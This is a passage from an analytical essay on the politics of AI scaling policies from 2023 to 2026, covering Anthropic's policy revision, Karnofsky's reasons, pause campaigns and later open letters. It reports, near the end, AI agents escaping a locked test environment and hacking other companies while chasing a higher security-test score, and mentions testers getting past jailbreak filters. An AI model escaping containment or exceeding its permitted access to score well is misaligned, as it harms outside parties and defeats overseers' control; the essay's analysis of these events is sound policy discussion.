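Leahy and Alfour argued in an October 2023 essay that scaling policies made a stop look like a fringe demand. In 2026, I.M.J. McInnis, whom thezvi quotes, similarly accused Amodei of "Overton-window-closing". McInnis argued that leading developers help create political will, and that Amodei should therefore tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable instead of disparaging the idea.

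Both accounts can be true. A minister who compares a worldwide halt with a scaling policy may find the policy more reasonable and the halt more extreme. The main disagreement is about whether governments will then treat the policy as a first step or go no further.

| Account | What would support it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Radical demands help moderate ones | People rate a scaling policy more highly if they have just read a demand for a halt; officials say that campaigners made moderate rules easier to accept | Several governments passed moderate laws while pause groups were campaigning |
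| Moderate proposals hurt radical ones | Support for a halt falls among people who have just read about scaling policies; officials cite company policies as a reason not to go further | A British minister counted companies' policies as an achievement; ARC Evals changed its wording because readers worried about this effect |

The laws are the most important item in the table. GovAI reports that eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that these became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Moderate ideas became law and a pause did not, as one would expect on either account. Karnofsky's simpler explanation, which relies on neither account, is that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do.

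Control AI's polls are weak evidence against the second account. British support for banning smarter-than-human AI was 60% both before and after sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. If scaling policies had made a ban seem extreme to the public, support should have fallen. But the poll question had changed, most respondents had probably never heard of the policies, and Leahy and Alfour were mainly worried about the effect on politicians and journalists.

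### The 2023 predictions and the 2026 revision

Anthropic's third policy took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI explains that the old policy started with strict requirements, which the company could lower if competitors had nothing equivalent. The new one starts with weaker requirements, and the company will adopt stricter ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause alone when it cannot keep risks acceptable. The company also promised new Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding safety goals.

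| What people said in 2023 | Who said it | How it looked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy contains clear conditions for a pause | Hubinger | The text did, but Anthropic removed the commitment |
| Anthropic could meet or redefine its conditions and would never have to stop | A critic in the comments on MIRI's review | Mostly right so far |
| The policy is "nothing" | Leahy | Wrong about protections, closer to right about stopping |
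| Voluntary policies make regulation more likely | Christiano | Right about transparency rules, not about strict limits |
| Governments may settle for voluntary policies | Wasil | Wrong in California, New York and the European Union, though their laws are mild |

thezvi reported in April 2026 that a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause had fallen to about 0%. Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest confidence in the policy, and asked people to notice how often his cynicism proved right. In the comments on a LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disputed how well anyone could document his earlier scepticism. Other critics, including Leahy, had put theirs in writing in 2023.

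### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy and disputes that it had failed at its main purpose. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that his goals for the policies in 2023 were to make companies work urgently on protections, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He thought it bad for responsible developers to slow down while others went ahead.

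His earlier writing partly supports him. He had usually described regulation as the way to get a pause, and ARC Evals' introduction had suggested an exception for developers whose rivals kept scaling. Readers found a commitment in one of his reports to delay development "if needed", but he pointed out that the same report discussed exceptions.

Anthropic's staff have a worse record. When a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that much of the first policy's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far firmer than they proved. He called this poor judgement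 and admitted to sharing in it. His account is stronger evidence than Habryka's memory because he was criticising his own side.

Hubinger answered that he had only described what the policy said and had never claimed that Anthropic would not change it. His earlier words can be read that way, but his answer supports Elmore's complaint that a company can rewrite its own policy.

One of Karnofsky's reasons for the change was that the old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its most dangerous future models from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that they would build such models within two years, and he saw no way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. He also thought the threat of a pause distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could do the company great damage,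 so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not, though he did not think they had yet made an unreasonable decision.

Karnofsky's most interesting reason is what he calls the "grey zone", in which nobody can show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that a company that paused at such a moment would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thought a pause by one company might be right in other circumstances, but did not trust himself to define them in advance.

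This is Soares's complaint about the burden of proof, seen from inside a company. When the evidence is unclear, whoever bears the burden of proof loses, and voluntary policies place that burden on the person who wants to stop. Karnofsky's point about pressure also supports the outsiders. If staff struggle to judge a model impartially when one answer would be ruinous for their employer, someone else should judge it. He conceded that the world could not leave this up to the companies.

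### What the policies achieved

Karnofsky's best example of success is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. To stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, many departments had to work together to build filters into products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. He believes this would not have happened without something very like the scaling policy, but he is less sure that the result justified all the effort.

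Habryka doubted that the protections made much difference, estimating that about ten hours' work would defeat them on any model. Other readers objected that his example involved a chemical weapon, while the protections covered only biological ones. A tester then reported getting past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. So the filters were an obstacle, but perhaps not a large one for a determined group.

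Karnofsky called the effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to improve its defences against theft of model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. But he worried that the company had neglected many duller improvements that would protect it from a wider range of attacks. He was more positive about the written reports, because staff who wanted to weaken a protection now had to consider how they would explain the change in the next report.

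GovAI first disliked the new policy but later viewed it more favorably. Its analysis compares three choices for Anthropic, which were to keep its commitment and pause, keep the commitment and use the exception, or drop the commitment and explain why. Anthropic believed that pausing would have left it unable to do leading safety research. Using the exception would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. GovAI preferred the third choice. It also welcomed the reports on internal models, because a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it.

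GovAI also had concerns about the revision. A pause would have been a credible warning that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and people will not be alarmed in the same way if the company reports high risk but defends a release. Another concern was that Anthropic still chooses its own goals and judges its own progress. GovAI argues that if the company believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should be pressing harder for regulation. GovAI was less troubled than some critics by the loss of the commitment, partly because it had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. That is a reasonable defence of the revision, but in making it GovAI concedes the outsiders' original point about the promise. Anthropic has kept revising the document, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

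### Whether the policies drew effort away from regulation

Habryka made the broadest criticism in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that in 2023 the safety community had to choose between asking governments to slow AI directly and asking companies and governments to agree on conditions for slowing it later. He estimated that about 60% of the community's talent and funding moved to the second approach, with much of it going to companies and much of the rest to METR and Apollo, which both test models. He called this a huge waste because, he said, hardly anyone had adopted real conditions and the few who did had come to regret it.

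Karnofsky replied that interest in testing models was older than scaling policies and had always attracted more resources. He also thought Habryka was comparing a narrow proposal with a very broad one. Habryka counted legal liability for harm caused by AI and a halt to new data centres as direct regulation, and he could point to bills or proposals for both. Karnofsky counted only measures openly intended to slow AI, and saw almost no progress on those. He thought the practice of testing for dangerous abilities and adding protections to match had influenced both companies and laws.

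The figures are only impressions. A METR recruiter said that just two or three of its current staff had left full-time technical safety jobs to join. Another commenter listed more than a dozen staff with a history in AI safety, and the recruiter admitted overstating the point. The recruiter also named about thirty experienced safety researchers at Anthropic, which suggests that the company attracted far more of them than the testing organisations did. Habryka had said that scaling policies shaped most of Anthropic's safety work, but lowered his estimate to 15–20% after Karnofsky objected.

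It is also not clear that these people would otherwise have campaigned for regulation. After talking with Elmore, Miles was glad that somebody was organising protests but was still unwilling to organise them himself. Many technical researchers probably felt the same and would have found other technical work.

The loss of time may have mattered more than the loss of staff. Karnofsky believes the policies appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to score the companies' policies for the Bletchley summit, accused Anthropic's staff of using their commitments to argue for voluntary measures just when governments were more willing to consider stricter ones. Thomas answered that the aim had been to make such rules easier to pass by showing that they worked. Strict rules did not pass. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, it was a bad time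 to offer a compromise, but nobody can show that governments would have gone further without it.

### The letters and statements of 2026

In the summer of 2026 company employees began asking for some of what the campaigners wanted. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score better on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adjust. OpenAI's temporary pause, which it made on its own, was due to an accident rather than a model crossing a threshold in a scaling policy.

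A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. All 1,134 first-day signatories worked at companies building advanced AI, and Amodei was among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI supported the aim as a company and predicted in a statement that at some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 2026).

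The letter's proposal resembles the "off switch" that MIRI had wanted governments to build, and it partly meets PauseAI's 2023 request that companies support a pause in principle. But the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, while PauseAI wanted to stop immediately. The letter also did not commit any employer to stop if the government did nothing.

Amodei went further that autumn, calling for a slowdown in September and proposing a law in November that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In 2023 he had described pausing as the most extreme version of an extreme view. He still opposed a general pause, but he now wanted the state to have the power to impose a delay, which was much closer to what Miotti and Wasil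 had asked for before Bletchley.

This did not reconcile him with the campaigners. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The centre's own press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that it "joined" the coalition.

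Most of the main critics from 2023 signed, including Soares, Leahy, Miotti, Tegmark, Elmore and Meindertsma. The statement says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That is unfair to the February revision, which the company announced and Karnofsky defended at length. The accusation of racing is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic kept building stronger models while asking for rules to slow everyone down. Its defence, as in February, is that stopping alone would only give others the lead. Insiders and outsiders had moved closer on what governments should do, but still disagreed about what a company should do before governments act.

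The choice of Anthropic as the target also suggests distrust. Anthropic promised more than most of its rivals, and the statement singles it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". A reader of thezvi's article had already complained that safety advocates were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than OpenAI for dismissing the idea of safety.

Many of the other signatories don't want AI to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points to Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster technological progress under the name Beff Jezos, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They could sign alongside people who want a halt because the statement objects to Anthropic's conduct and proposes no policy for the industry. Hugging Face runs one of the main websites where developers share model weights, the practice Elmore had protested against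 at Meta.
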